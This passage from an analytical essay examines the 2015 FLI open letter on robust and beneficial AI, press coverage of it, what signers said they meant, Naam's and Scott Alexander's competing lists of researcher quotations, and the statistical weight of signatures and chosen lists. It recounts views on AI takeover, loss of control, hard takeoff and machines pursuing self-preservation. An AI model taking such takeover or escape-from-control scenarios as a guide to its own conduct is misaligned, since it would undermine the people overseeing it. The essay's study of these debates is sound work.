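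The date on FLI's page is also misleading. The page gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, but FLI announced the letter on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). FLI's press release about its research grants carries the same October date, though its text is dated 1 July, so FLI probably moved its older pages to a new website that day in October. The letter came before both Musk's gift to FLI and FLI's letter on autonomous weapons, but a reader who trusts the October date will think it came after them.

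### The headlines

The signers asked for more AI research of a certain kind, with no limit on any other kind, and made no pledge. Readers who saw only the headlines would have got a different impression. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), published by the technology news site CNET, opened by mentioning a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which it placed decades away. Its next sentence described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control". The BBC headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* also described a pledge, and wrongly suggested that the signers wanted to restrict research.

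The BBC's story was better than its headline, because it mentioned the economic research and the benefits the signers hoped for. But it ended with Hawking's warning from December, which a hurried reader might easily have taken for part of the letter. Cecilia Tilli, a signer who worked at Bostrom's institute, collected similar headlines from Mashable, Live Science, New Scientist and Wired. Mashable's headline described Musk and Hawking as warning of AI's dangers.

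Erik Sofge attacked this coverage in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He found the letter "pretty bloodless" and noted that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter or the document. He concluded that journalists were not merely confused but "lying to you."

Sofge was right about the letter's text and, unlike the other reporters, he telephoned people involved. But he overcorrected. He wrote that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", which the two people he quoted could not have established. He also presented FLI as having no particular urgency about the subject. When Musk announced his $10 million gift and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, Sofge added a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in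 acting on superintelligence. FLI was relaxed about the coverage, at least in public. Its announcement of the letter linked to the Popular Science, BBC and CNET stories together as "sample media coverage".

### What signers said they meant

Bart Selman, one of the people Sofge telephoned, had helped with the document and had spoken in San Juan about the intelligence explosion. He said the press always went for the extreme angle of superintelligence taking over. The signers, he said, were trying to show that this was only one possible worry, and "it's not that big of a worry for us." According to Sofge, the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. Selman's example was a system that reaches a broad goal in a way its makers had not anticipated.

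He also explained his calm by saying that computer scientists know many problems get exponentially harder as they grow, so a machine with far more computing power may not be far more capable. He still thought "a few people" should try to define the problem, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. This is the weakest form of the control claim. It is harder to tell whom he meant by "us", since Russell had also signed and was worried.

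Sofge also spoke to Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI who was then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. The coverage alarmed her because it dealt almost entirely with superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, also explained his views in The Conversation article *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, where he disclosed that he was an early signer. He thought that AI capable of threatening society's future was probably some way off. Researchers had been putting it 30 or 40 years away for the last 30 or 40 years, he wrote, and he made the same estimate. He called climate change and the financial crisis more imminent dangers, and he thought the urgent AI questions were autonomous weapons and jobs.

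Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, expressed a similar view in a statement from Oregon State University, where he taught. He welcomed the "long-overdue attention" to AI's risks, but his main concern was that AI systems, like most complicated machinery, might not always work. He was less worried that they would overwhelm humanity.

Signers closer to the existential-risk institutes described the letter in stronger terms. Tilli summarised it for Slate as making three claims, the last being that AI has great potential to help people but "can also be extremely damaging". The letter contains nothing that strong. She also wrote that AI researchers aim to build systems that perceive and act at or above human level, whereas the letter mentions only systems that perceive and act. She complained about alarmist headlines in the same article, so she is unlikely to have been exaggerating on purpose.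 She probably read the letter in light of what she already believed, as Walsh and Selman did.

Eight months earlier, Russell and Tegmark had put their own view much more strongly in a 2014 article in The Independent, written with two other scientists. It said of AI that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) noted that all four scientists signed FLI's letter. If FLI had included that sentence in the letter, it would have learned much more from each signature, but would probably have collected fewer from people like Walsh.

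The fullest statement by signers was Dietterich and Horvitz's (2015) *Rise of Concerns about AI*, which appeared that October in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of what computational complexity allows, although a self-improving system might make significant jumps in ability. They noted "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. They thought a system could be dangerous without being especially clever, for instance if people gave it unsupervised access to weapons, financial markets or machines that make biological molecules.

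Computer scientists must go on investigating possible loss of control of machine intelligence, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote, even if they judge the risks "very small and far in the future". Either side of the dispute could quote half of that sentence, but the whole sentence makes their position clear on a point the AAAI panel had left unclear in 2009. They wanted "deeper study" of how superintelligence or something else might lead to even a temporary loss of control, and new safety practices if that study found a significant risk.

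They thought nearer risks mattered more, and named five of them:

- errors in AI software, including bad behaviour in situations that the designers had not foreseen
- cyberattacks, for example by someone who tampers with the data a system learns from
- orders that a machine takes too literally, such as a self-driving car that does 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible
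- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing
- the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth

The risk that a machine will take orders too literally links their nearer-term concerns to Bostrom's. They said that many stories of out-of-control superintelligences are variations on this risk. But they regarded it as a familiar engineering problem, and expected to deal with it by building systems that reason about what people intend and ask when unsure. Bostrom described the same fault but thought it might become much harder to correct, or even impossible, once the machine was cleverer than its makers.

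This article is better evidence of what Dietterich and Horvitz believed than their signatures are, because they chose their own words, wrote for colleagues who could contradict them, and did so after nine months of publicity. They accepted the research claim and the control claim, and leaned against the danger claim. But they were not typical signers, since one was president of AAAI, the other was a former president, and both had commented on drafts of the research document. Most of the other signers never published anything comparable, so nobody can assume they would have agreed.

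### Open Philanthropy's two possibilities

Two months before that article appeared, Open Philanthropy published its argument that the letter gave cause for concern whether or not signers meant to support research on loss of control. Its staff thought that if signers did not mean to support it, signing without a disclaimer suggested "a general lack of engagement with this question".

The argument is sound for signers who supported such research. For those who were not calling for it, the argument assumes that they had not thought about it, an assumption outsiders can check.

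The assumption is false for several of the best-known signers. Horvitz and Selman had run the AAAI panel, which included a group on the pace and control of AI, and Etzioni had been a member. Horvitz had also set up a long-running study of AI at Stanford that included loss of control among its topics. Mitchell and Dietterich had discussed the subject with Open Philanthropy itself in February and April 2014. Some signers had also made their views public. Selman and Walsh both said in January 2015 that superintelligence was not their main worry, and Horvitz had told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control.

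Open Philanthropy's two possibilities leave out signers who had thought about loss of control, judged the danger small or distant, and signed because they favoured research on reliable AI in general. Some also wanted a little work on control. This is an ordinary position for an expert to hold, and it gives an outsider some reason to be less worried, though how much depends on how reliable the signers' judgement is.

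The staff's complaint was still partly justified. Selman's argument about complexity took up a few lines in a magazine, and Dietterich and Horvitz gave it one sentence and conceded that "formal work has not been undertaken" to explore an intelligence explosion in depth. If engagement means publishing an argument in enough detail for others to check, most of the doubters had not engaged, but that was equally true before the letter came out. Signing a letter about robust AI in 2015 did not make a researcher who had never analysed the problem any more negligent, so the signatures added no support to the complaint. The staff called their preliminary report a "shallow overview", and later added a note at the top of Open Philanthropy's page saying that they had updated their thinking.

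### Other reasons to sign

One motive for the letter was to calm the public. Selman and Krakovna both described it as an attempt to show that the field was behaving responsibly, and Walsh presented it as a response to the fears that Hawking and Musk had aroused. In 2009, the AAAI panel had recommended that scientists reassure people about the more radical outcomes. Microsoft's summary of the article by Dietterich and Horvitz includes public fear among the risks to consider. CSER's colleagues at Cambridge also offered reassurance in CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, which explained why people had signed. Its writer said that, luckily, human-level AI was "still decades away, or possibly even centuries".

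If a professor signed to tell the public that sensible people were handling the problem, his signature is slightly better evidence of confidence than of alarm, which reverses the usual reading. Nobody knows how many signers had this motive. FLI existed to reduce risks to humanity's survival, and its founders had reasons for publishing the letter besides reassuring the public.

Money is another possible motive, since the letter called for more research and researchers depend on grants. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported that Musk announced his $10 million gift publicly on 15 January. That was four days after the letter's release. He had already told the conference participants in San Juan, but hundreds of people had signed by 14 January, and most of them had not been there. They may have hoped that the letter would bring in funding from somewhere, but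 they can't have been after Musk's money in particular unless the news had leaked.

The same dates cast doubt on FLI's later account of the gift. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI credited the "widespread agreement" among signers with moving Musk to pay for the programme. Musk explained that "all these leading AI researchers" were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. But he had promised the money at the conference, before the letter was public. A draft had circulated there, so the participants' agreement may well have influenced him, although that of the thousands who signed later cannot have. Musk's paraphrase also added the word "safety", which the letter does not contain.

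Some signers did receive grants. Kumar listed Dietterich and Francesca Rossi among the winners, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also named Russell. But the grants were small. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams shared about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000. That can pay a doctoral student for a few years, but it would not have tempted LeCun, who ran a laboratory at Facebook. GiveWell reported that several applicants had considered withdrawing because the money hardly justified the work of applying. Much of the funding also went to projects unrelated to superintelligence, such as Dietterich's on systems that notice when they face an unfamiliar situation.

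Researchers who wanted grants could also believe in the research. Dietterich openly welcomed the attention "and funding to support it", and his later article shows that he meant what he said about reliability. The funding motive weakens the signatures mainly as evidence for the danger claim, which they hardly supported anyway. The most common reason for signing was probably that the letter was mild, respected colleagues had already signed it, and declining would have required finding an objection.

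### The letter on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 FLI published another open letter, whose signers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. A signature can be much stronger evidence of what someone believed when the letter asks for something, as this one did. About 1,500 researchers in AI, robotics and technology signed within about a week, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

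The January letter did not mention weapons, though GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the new letter as a more forceful version of it. The document attached to the January letter did mention weapons, but only in questions, such as whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban. Six months later, FLI took a position and sought signatures for it.

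Informed people opposed the ban. Walsh had arranged a debate on it for AAAI's annual conference that January, at which the roboticist Ronald Arkin was to argue against it, so a researcher who signed in July was taking a side against identifiable colleagues. FLI also counted researchers separately from other signers. A later copy of the letter, in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots AI powered killer robots could be impossible to turn off*, lists 3,462 AI and robotics researchers and 18,909 others, which means researchers made up about 15 per cent of the total. If the same proportion held for the January letter, about 1,700 of its 11,251 signers would have been researchers, but FLI's page gives no such breakdown and the two letters may have attracted different kinds of people.

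An equally specific letter about superintelligence would have had to ask for something a sceptic could refuse, such as a large public research programme on how to keep control of machines cleverer than people. Legg might have signed such a letter and LeCun might not, and outsiders would have learned more from either decision than from the two signatures they got.

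## The competing lists of quotations from May 2015

A quotation can show more of what a researcher believed than a signature on FLI's letter, because the researcher chose the words. A signature shows only that someone could accept four mild paragraphs. In May 2015 two bloggers quoted AI researchers to show what they thought of the danger, and came to opposite conclusions. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, quoted four researchers who were not worried. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with twelve names on the other side. Naam and Alexander chose whom to quote and where to end each quotation, so a reader has to check both lists entry by entry.

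### Naam's four sceptics

Naam made his case in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He had managed AI researchers for many years, and while at Microsoft he had briefed Bill Gates on progress in search. As far as he knew, Gates, Hawking and Musk had done no substantial work on AI, so he asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. He quoted Michael Littman of Brown University, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Andrew Ng of Baidu and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

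Littman's statement is the clearest. He called "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic, which rejects the claims of danger and takeover, at least for machines that wake up. Naam quoted him fairly, including his warning about trading programs and power grids.

Etzioni objected that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", because it supposes that a clever computer will create its own goals and have its own will. If he is right, no machine will seize power out of ambition. But this doesn't count against Bostrom's version of the takeover claim, which needs only a carelessly specified goal. Stuart Russell had already made this reply to other critics, writing that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, presented Russell's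 comment as a description of its own position.

Ng said most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to "sentience and consciousness", but none of the five claims involves consciousness.

In Naam's excerpt, LeCun says that some people ask what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards, and that most of them are not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". The excerpt ends there, without an answer to their question or an opinion about risk.

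Naam added his own argument that nobody would want a self-driving car with opinions, because it might ask for a raise or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will build machines with wills, but it doesn't address Dietterich and Horvitz's example, in which a car with no opinions drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger is in a hurry.

In the quotations Naam printed, only Littman and Etzioni reject anything close to the danger or takeover claims. None of the four people quoted mentions research on keeping AI under control, although Etzioni and LeCun had both signed FLI's letter.

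### Alexander's twelve names

Alexander's reply was online by 22 May. He accused Naam of quoting "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers" as every other article, and offered "kind of a counter-list". He wanted to show that leading researchers had helped raise the subject of AI risk from the beginning.

He said he included only full professors at good universities with highly cited papers, or respected scientists at big companies. They also had to work on AI and machine learning and to have made "multiple strong statements" about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

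Because of the "and/or", the test admits a professor who expects human-level AI in 20 years and thinks it will be wonderful, as well as one who expects it in 300 years and dreads it. Alexander then loosened the rule by adding that some people on the list had only called the subject important and worthy of further study, which even Ruth, the imaginary engineer, would say.

The table shows Alexander's source for each person's views and the boldest of the five claims that the quoted words support. It notes the timing claim separately.

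| Name | Kind of source | Boldest claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Own website and essay; his report of private conversations | Danger |
| David McAllester | Newspaper report; own blog; another blogger's account of a chat | Danger in the newspaper, control in his own blog |
| Hans Moravec | Amazon's description of his book | Takeover, which he welcomed; also timing |
| Shane Legg | Own dissertation; interview | Danger, by implication; also timing |
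| Steve Omohundro | Own paper | Control |
| Murray Shanahan | Amazon's description of his forthcoming book | Takeover, as one possibility |
| Marcus Hutter | Own paper | Timing, loosely |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Own book chapter; answer on Reddit | Control; also timing |
| Richard Sutton | Conference talk; a mention in a book by Glenn Beck | Takeover; also timing |
| Andrew Davison | Own website | Timing |
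| Alan Turing (died 1954) | Lecture | Takeover |
| I. J. Good (died 2009) | Own paper | None as quoted |

On a generous count, three of the ten living people support the danger claim: Russell, Legg and McAllester.

Russell's entry is the strongest. He wrote on his website that AI was likely to succeed and that "unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits". Alexander also quoted Russell's essay for Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate. In it, Russell said that capable machines with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems".

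The full essay is more hopeful than the excerpt, because Russell went on to list five reasons for optimism. One was that machines could learn human values from the enormous record people have left of what they do and what they think about it. Another was that companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem, because nobody will buy a household robot that misunderstands its owner. He also thought designers could make a machine cautious and very unsure of what people want, so that it would consult them before doing anything serious.

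Restoring this passage makes Russell's claim conditional, with catastrophe a real prospect if AI researchers carry on as they are. That does not put him in the other camp, since a person can think a danger both serious and avoidable. He gave no probability. In *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), CSER quoted him as saying that the case needed only "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. That possibility alone would support only the control claim. In spring 2015 he told Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that a machine which "got the basics right" about human values should be provably unable to do great harm, but he did not know whether more intelligent machines would need an ever more exact grasp of those values.

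Alexander also included Russell's statement that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". This is evidence about the views of unnamed colleagues, so readers could not check it.

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in his dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a later interview, he said he expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and the risks to become practically important after that. Alexander added that Legg had signed FLI's letter, but wrongly called it a "petition on AI risks".

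The case for putting McAllester with them rests on a Pittsburgh newspaper, which reported that he thought self-improving machines inevitable and quoted him as calling the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He was milder on his own blog, where he wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that its early stages would be safe and give people time to experiment. He also made the control claim, writing that it was "prudent to consider the issue of friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are safe for people.

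Moravec, a roboticist, is on the list although he looked forward to the outcome that worried Russell. According to the Amazon description that Alexander quoted, Moravec expected machines to match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, and embraced them as "our evolutionary heirs". Russell's lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, name Moravec and Edward Fredkin as futurists who had suggested that once people have created higher intelligences, humanity's own preservation "may seem less important". Alexander later noted Fredkin among people to consider adding.

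Sutton's attitude was close to Moravec's. Alexander quoted the warning Sutton gave in Puerto Rico about "superintelligent adversaries", and was fair to include Sutton's view that ordinary humans would inevitably matter less. But he left out Sutton's objection to keeping such machines under human control.

Hutter and Davison were mainly making predictions about technology. Hutter wrote that this century "may witness a technological explosion", which is weaker than the timing claim. He described a society of simulated minds that run faster and faster without necessarily getting cleverer. His one ominous remark was that the value of an individual life would drop there. Davison, who works on robot vision, thought superhuman AI might arrive in "perhaps the next 20–30 years". He said he was not in the "super-optimistic camp", but that he would try to state facts and mostly leave out his opinions.

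Three more entries support, at most, the claim that harm is possible. Omohundro thought that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain basic drives, and that people had to understand these drives to build technology that serves humanity. Schmidhuber, asked on Reddit about AI risk, replied that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". He then discussed Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that change their own code only after proving that the change serves their original goal. He wrote that such a program would stay on the path its makers set, but that other people could build rivals with other goals, and the machines would compete. The entry for Shanahan quotes only Amazon's description of his book, which was due that August, so in May nobody could check the description against the published text. According to the description, some superhuman machines might help people and "some might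 go rogue".

Alexander's list includes Turing and Good, both dead by then, to show that the idea was old and respectable. Turing said that if thinking machines were possible, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The NZ Herald dated this passage to a lecture in 1951. It states the takeover claim plainly, though Turing introduced it as an assumption for the sake of argument. Alexander's quotation from Good's 1965 paper ends with the remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". It omits the rest of Good's sentence, the only part that bears on danger, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

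Naam had asked about opinions on AI in 2015, and Turing and Good had died by then. The quotations from the ten living people are not fully independent of the evidence from the Puerto Rico conference, because Russell, Legg, Shanahan and Sutton had all been there and Alexander thanked people from MIRI and FLI for help and suggestions.

Nobody on the list gave a probability of catastrophe. Such estimates are far more informative than phrases like "huge risks", and some later compilers included them where they could, as in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

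Even so, Alexander's list was enough to refute the claim that had provoked it, which was Popular Science's statement that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all researchers, and Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was a strong one. The list does not show whether many other researchers shared Russell's view, because Alexander had looked only for people who agreed with him.

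One of Alexander's readers objected to relying on AI researchers at all. He argued that people who are optimistic about finding life on Mars tend to become astrophysicists, so it is no surprise that some people in AI believe in superintelligence. Alexander replied that anyone who dismissed insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant had "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader answered, correctly, that both groups could be unreliable for different reasons. But the Mars comparison mostly weakens the claim about timing. People who enter a field because its goal excites them have a motive to think the goal is near, but if anything they also have a motive to think it is harmless.

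### The argument that both sides agreed

Alexander worried that rival lists would wrongly suggest a war between "believers" and "skeptics". In the articles he read about the sceptics, they argued that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

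He denied that the two sides disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. He cited Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey of AI researchers, in which the typical respondent expected it sooner than Bostrom did. He also cited a table of predictions collected by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute. Armstrong himself predicted the latest date in the table.

According to Alexander, sceptics and believers agreed that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem, and that nobody should panic or ban anything. The only difference he saw was that sceptics mentioned the work first and believers mentioned it last.

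His best evidence came from LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun compared this to the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was widely used, and added that there was "quite a bit of time".

This passage almost certainly comes from the same interview Naam used. In the passage, LeCun mentioned something Yoshua Bengio had written, and Popular Science, Naam's source, introduced Bengio as the researcher LeCun had mentioned in his last answer. Erik Sofge, who did the interviews, said he had picked people for their work in machine learning and deep learning, not for their published opinions, and he ran their answers nearly whole. Naam took a remark about who asks silly questions from LeCun's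 answers, and Alexander took an endorsement of precautions.

Alexander also quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who told NPR, the American public radio network, that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity. Horvitz doubted that a virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". Alexander treated these remarks as support from a supposed opponent.

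Alexander was right about the control claim, and this was a more useful finding than his list. Journalists had been presenting LeCun and Horvitz as leading sceptics, yet both said in their own words that possible loss of control already deserved some attention. Horvitz said so again that October in his article with Dietterich.

The researchers disagreed, however, about the danger claim. LeCun was willing to suppose the risk "very unlikely", Horvitz spoke of a "low, small chance", and Russell wrote of "huge risks". VentureBeat reported in January that Horvitz had dismissed doomsday scenarios as "science fiction". The Week's *Bill Gates* makes Horvitz's statements easier to reconcile, because it gives his prediction that people would not lose control and then his expectation that they would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use. He seems to have been confident partly because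 he expected people to take precautions. LeCun was calm mainly because he thought the problem was a long way off.

They also disagreed about how much work was needed. LeCun might have been satisfied with "a couple of bright people", but Russell told audiences that the work was urgent and that AI needed "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself". He wanted research on control to be as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion. In Sofge's summary, the researchers he interviewed saw superintelligence as a "low-priority research topic". To describe Russell and the sceptics in one sentence, Alexander had to greatly understate what Russell was asking for.

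Besides bans and panic, some sceptics objected to public claims that AI was dangerous, whether or not the people making them wanted to ban anything. Bengio told Popular Science, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, that what worried people in his field was "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might drive away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed in extreme danger might attack researchers.

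Alexander explained this sort of reaction sympathetically. He cited a 2013 post in which LeCun wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", and suggested that researchers were weighing the need for some early work against the risk of another backlash. This is plausible, but if it is true, sceptics had a professional reason to sound calm, so their public statements are weaker evidence of what they privately believed. That weakens Naam's list as evidence against Alexander, but it also makes Alexander's own quotations from LeCun harder to interpret.

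Near the end of his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander conceded that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He traced them to the idea of a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human to far superhuman AI so sudden that people have no time to respond. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study each problem in a real system and fix it before the next one appears. In a hard takeoff, they must have solved the control problem beforehand, and decades of preparation may not be enough.

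So the two sides disagreed about whether a hard takeoff was likely, a factual question that largely determines how worried a person should be. Someone who thinks it likely has a strong reason to accept the takeover claim, while someone who expects gradual progress can support a few researchers and then do other work.

Alexander also wrote that he saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions understood hard takeoff, "or really any of the technical work in this area". His example was the argument in Naam's post that smart computers would not create their own goals. He may have been right about his opponents, but if most researchers who expressed a view had not understood the arguments, their agreement that a little research would be sensible deserves little weight.

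### How FLI and others used such lists

Two days after Alexander's post, Krakovna (2015) wrote on FLI's website, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, that he had done "a comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers". She reprinted his rule for inclusion and his passage about agreement, but did not include any of the twelve names or mention hard takeoff. In her summary, AI researchers agreed that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

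This accurately describes LeCun, Horvitz and Russell. But Alexander had openly looked for people on one side, and Krakovna presented the result as a survey of the profession's leaders. FLI was also partly citing itself, since some of its people had helped Alexander with the post.

In August Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently left MIRI, published a different sort of list. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) collected rebuttals of particular critics and labelled each with the point in dispute. Of the critics he had answered himself, he described six as AI researchers, two more than Naam had quoted: Ng, Etzioni, LeCun, David Buchanan, Jeff Hawkins and Pedro Domingos. His labels give a better idea of the disagreement than Alexander's two word orders do. Several replies concern timelines, some concern whether machines would seek resources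 and self-preservation, and others address what he called "malevolence confusion", the belief that the argument requires evil machines.

Edge collected opinions by inviting people to contribute, and Open Philanthropy treated the resulting discussion as broadly representative of the objections. It began with an essay by the computer scientist Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI*, and Edge listed 18 people who replied. Only two, Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were clearly AI researchers, and they disagreed. The others included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and the geneticist George Church. Whatever the quality of their objections, these contributors could not represent the views of people who build AI.

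*What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) reports that Edge's annual question for 2015 drew nearly 200 essays on machines that think. The editors mentioned superintelligence and existential risk in the question, so an essay on those subjects does not show that its writer would have raised them unprompted. CSER noted that seven people connected with it had contributed, among them Russell, Shanahan, Bostrom and Tegmark. Russell's "species-ending" remark comes from this collection. He was also the first name on Alexander's list, the first signer of FLI's letter and an adviser to both CSER and FLI, so someone who read these sources separately could easily count him four or five times.

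The Wall Street Journal chose just three people for a discussion that month, according to Robohub's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat?* (2015). They were Jaan Tallinn and Francesca Rossi, who had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Guruduth Banavar, an IBM vice-president. A panel like this can present the arguments well, but the editors determined its balance of opinion by choosing whom to invite.

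The Epoch Times published a collection of AI academics' opinions in the same week as Alexander's post. A Slashdot user, DaveS7, quoted its introduction in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*. The introduction led with the 18 per cent of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey who chose the worst possible outcome. The first reply was "Funny, that spin", and another reader posted the full results, in which 52 per cent expected a good outcome. A reader who knew the survey only from the introduction would have expected the academics' quotations to express alarm.

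A year later the website TechEmergence came closer to a survey by putting the same questions to everyone it approached. It asked 33 researchers, nearly all with doctorates, to name the most likely AI-related risk in the next 20 years and in the next 100. *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks* (Faggella, 2016) reports that for the next 20 years, 36 per cent named automation and its economic effects, and 18 per cent saw no risk. For the next 100 years, 27 per cent named human mismanagement of AI and 21 per cent named automation. Faggella called the 36 per cent a "majority", although it was 12 of the 33 researchers.

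Emerj's *Risks of AI*, the company's own account under its later name, states the limits more openly. The staff created the categories after reading the answers, and they warned that 33 researchers were not an extensive consensus. The categories can also hide much of what a researcher said. Andras Kornai named financial algorithms, apparently an economic worry, but he called them "super-intelligences without human-centric goals", which is close to Bostrom's fear. Danko Nikolic dismissed the dangers as "a kind of science fiction" and then said AI might widen the gap between rich and poor.

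The wording of the question matters even more. A researcher who put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent and the chance of mass unemployment at 90 per cent would have answered "unemployment", because TechEmergence asked for the most likely risk, not the worst. Ruth would have given the same answer.

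## How much a chosen list can show about a whole field

Alexander's list refuted the claim that no real AI researcher was worried about superintelligence. To show that most were worried, he would have needed to choose researchers from a known population by a rule that didn't depend on their opinions.

Alexander explained the difference four months after his list, in Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). The post opened with many news stories about cardiologists who performed needless operations, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. He then admitted that, as far as he knew, cardiologists were as ethical as anyone else, and that he had picked on them because one had yelled at him. The same can be done to any large group. He pointed out that if one person in a thousand is a robber, someone could collect a million true stories about robbers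 from a country of a billion people without showing whether robbery is unusually common there.

### Ten chosen names and 50 random ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 5,000 researchers and a compiler wants to name ten who are worried about AI. The compiler has 100 people to choose from if 2 per cent of the field is worried, and 2,000 if 40 per cent is. A competent compiler will find ten either way. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, is therefore close to 1, and the list should barely change anyone's view of which percentage is right.

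Now suppose that someone draws 50 of the 5,000 names at random, asks all 50 people whether they are worried, and finds that 20 are. If only 2 per cent of the field were worried, a sample of 50 would include one worried person on average. Finding 20 is more than a billion billion times as probable if 40 per cent of the field is worried as if 2 per cent is, and nearly 200 times as probable as if 20 per cent is. The sample still gives only a rough estimate, and the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 28 and 54 per cent.

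Ten chosen names prove that at least ten of the 5,000, or 0.2 per cent, are worried. This minimum rises if the compiler chooses from a smaller pool, and Alexander said he was considering only the most prestigious researchers. If just 200 people in the world met his standard, ten names would mean that at least 5 per cent of them were worried. Had the share been 2 per cent, he would have found only four.

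But Alexander was less strict about what counted as worry, and on a generous count only three of his living researchers support the danger claim. Three is 1.5 per cent of the people who met his standard of prestige if there were 200 of them, and 0.15 per cent if there were 2,000. He might have found more had he kept looking, so these percentages are minimums, not estimates.

### What one signature adds

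A signature is also evidence about whether the individual signer is worried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of worried researchers would sign a letter as mild as FLI's, and so would 30 per cent of unworried ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a reader who thought a researcher was 10 per cent likely to be worried should raise that to about 18 per cent on seeing the signature.

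Suppose that ten of 100 researchers are worried, and that six of them sign, along with 27 of the 90 who are unworried. Only six of the 33 signers, or 18 per cent, are then worried, which is a smaller rise from 10 per cent than many people expect. Worried researchers are twice as likely to sign, but there are nine times as many unworried ones. A missing signature is weak evidence too, since four of the 67 researchers who don't sign, or 6 per cent, are worried.

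A signature on a blunter letter would be much stronger evidence. If the letter included a warning that superintelligence might end humanity, perhaps 40 per cent of worried researchers would sign it and only 2 per cent of the rest. The ratio would then be 20, and a signature would raise the same reader's estimate that the signer was worried from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

A large number of signatures on a mild letter could in principle show how many researchers were worried, if someone knew how many had considered the letter and what share of them signed. On the figures above, about 31 per cent would sign if 2 per cent of the field were worried, and 42 per cent would sign if 40 per cent were. But nobody knows how many AI researchers read FLI's letter and didn't sign it. Nobody knows how willing worried and unworried researchers really were to sign, either, and a small error in those figures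 would be larger than the difference between the two results.

### The same people in three places

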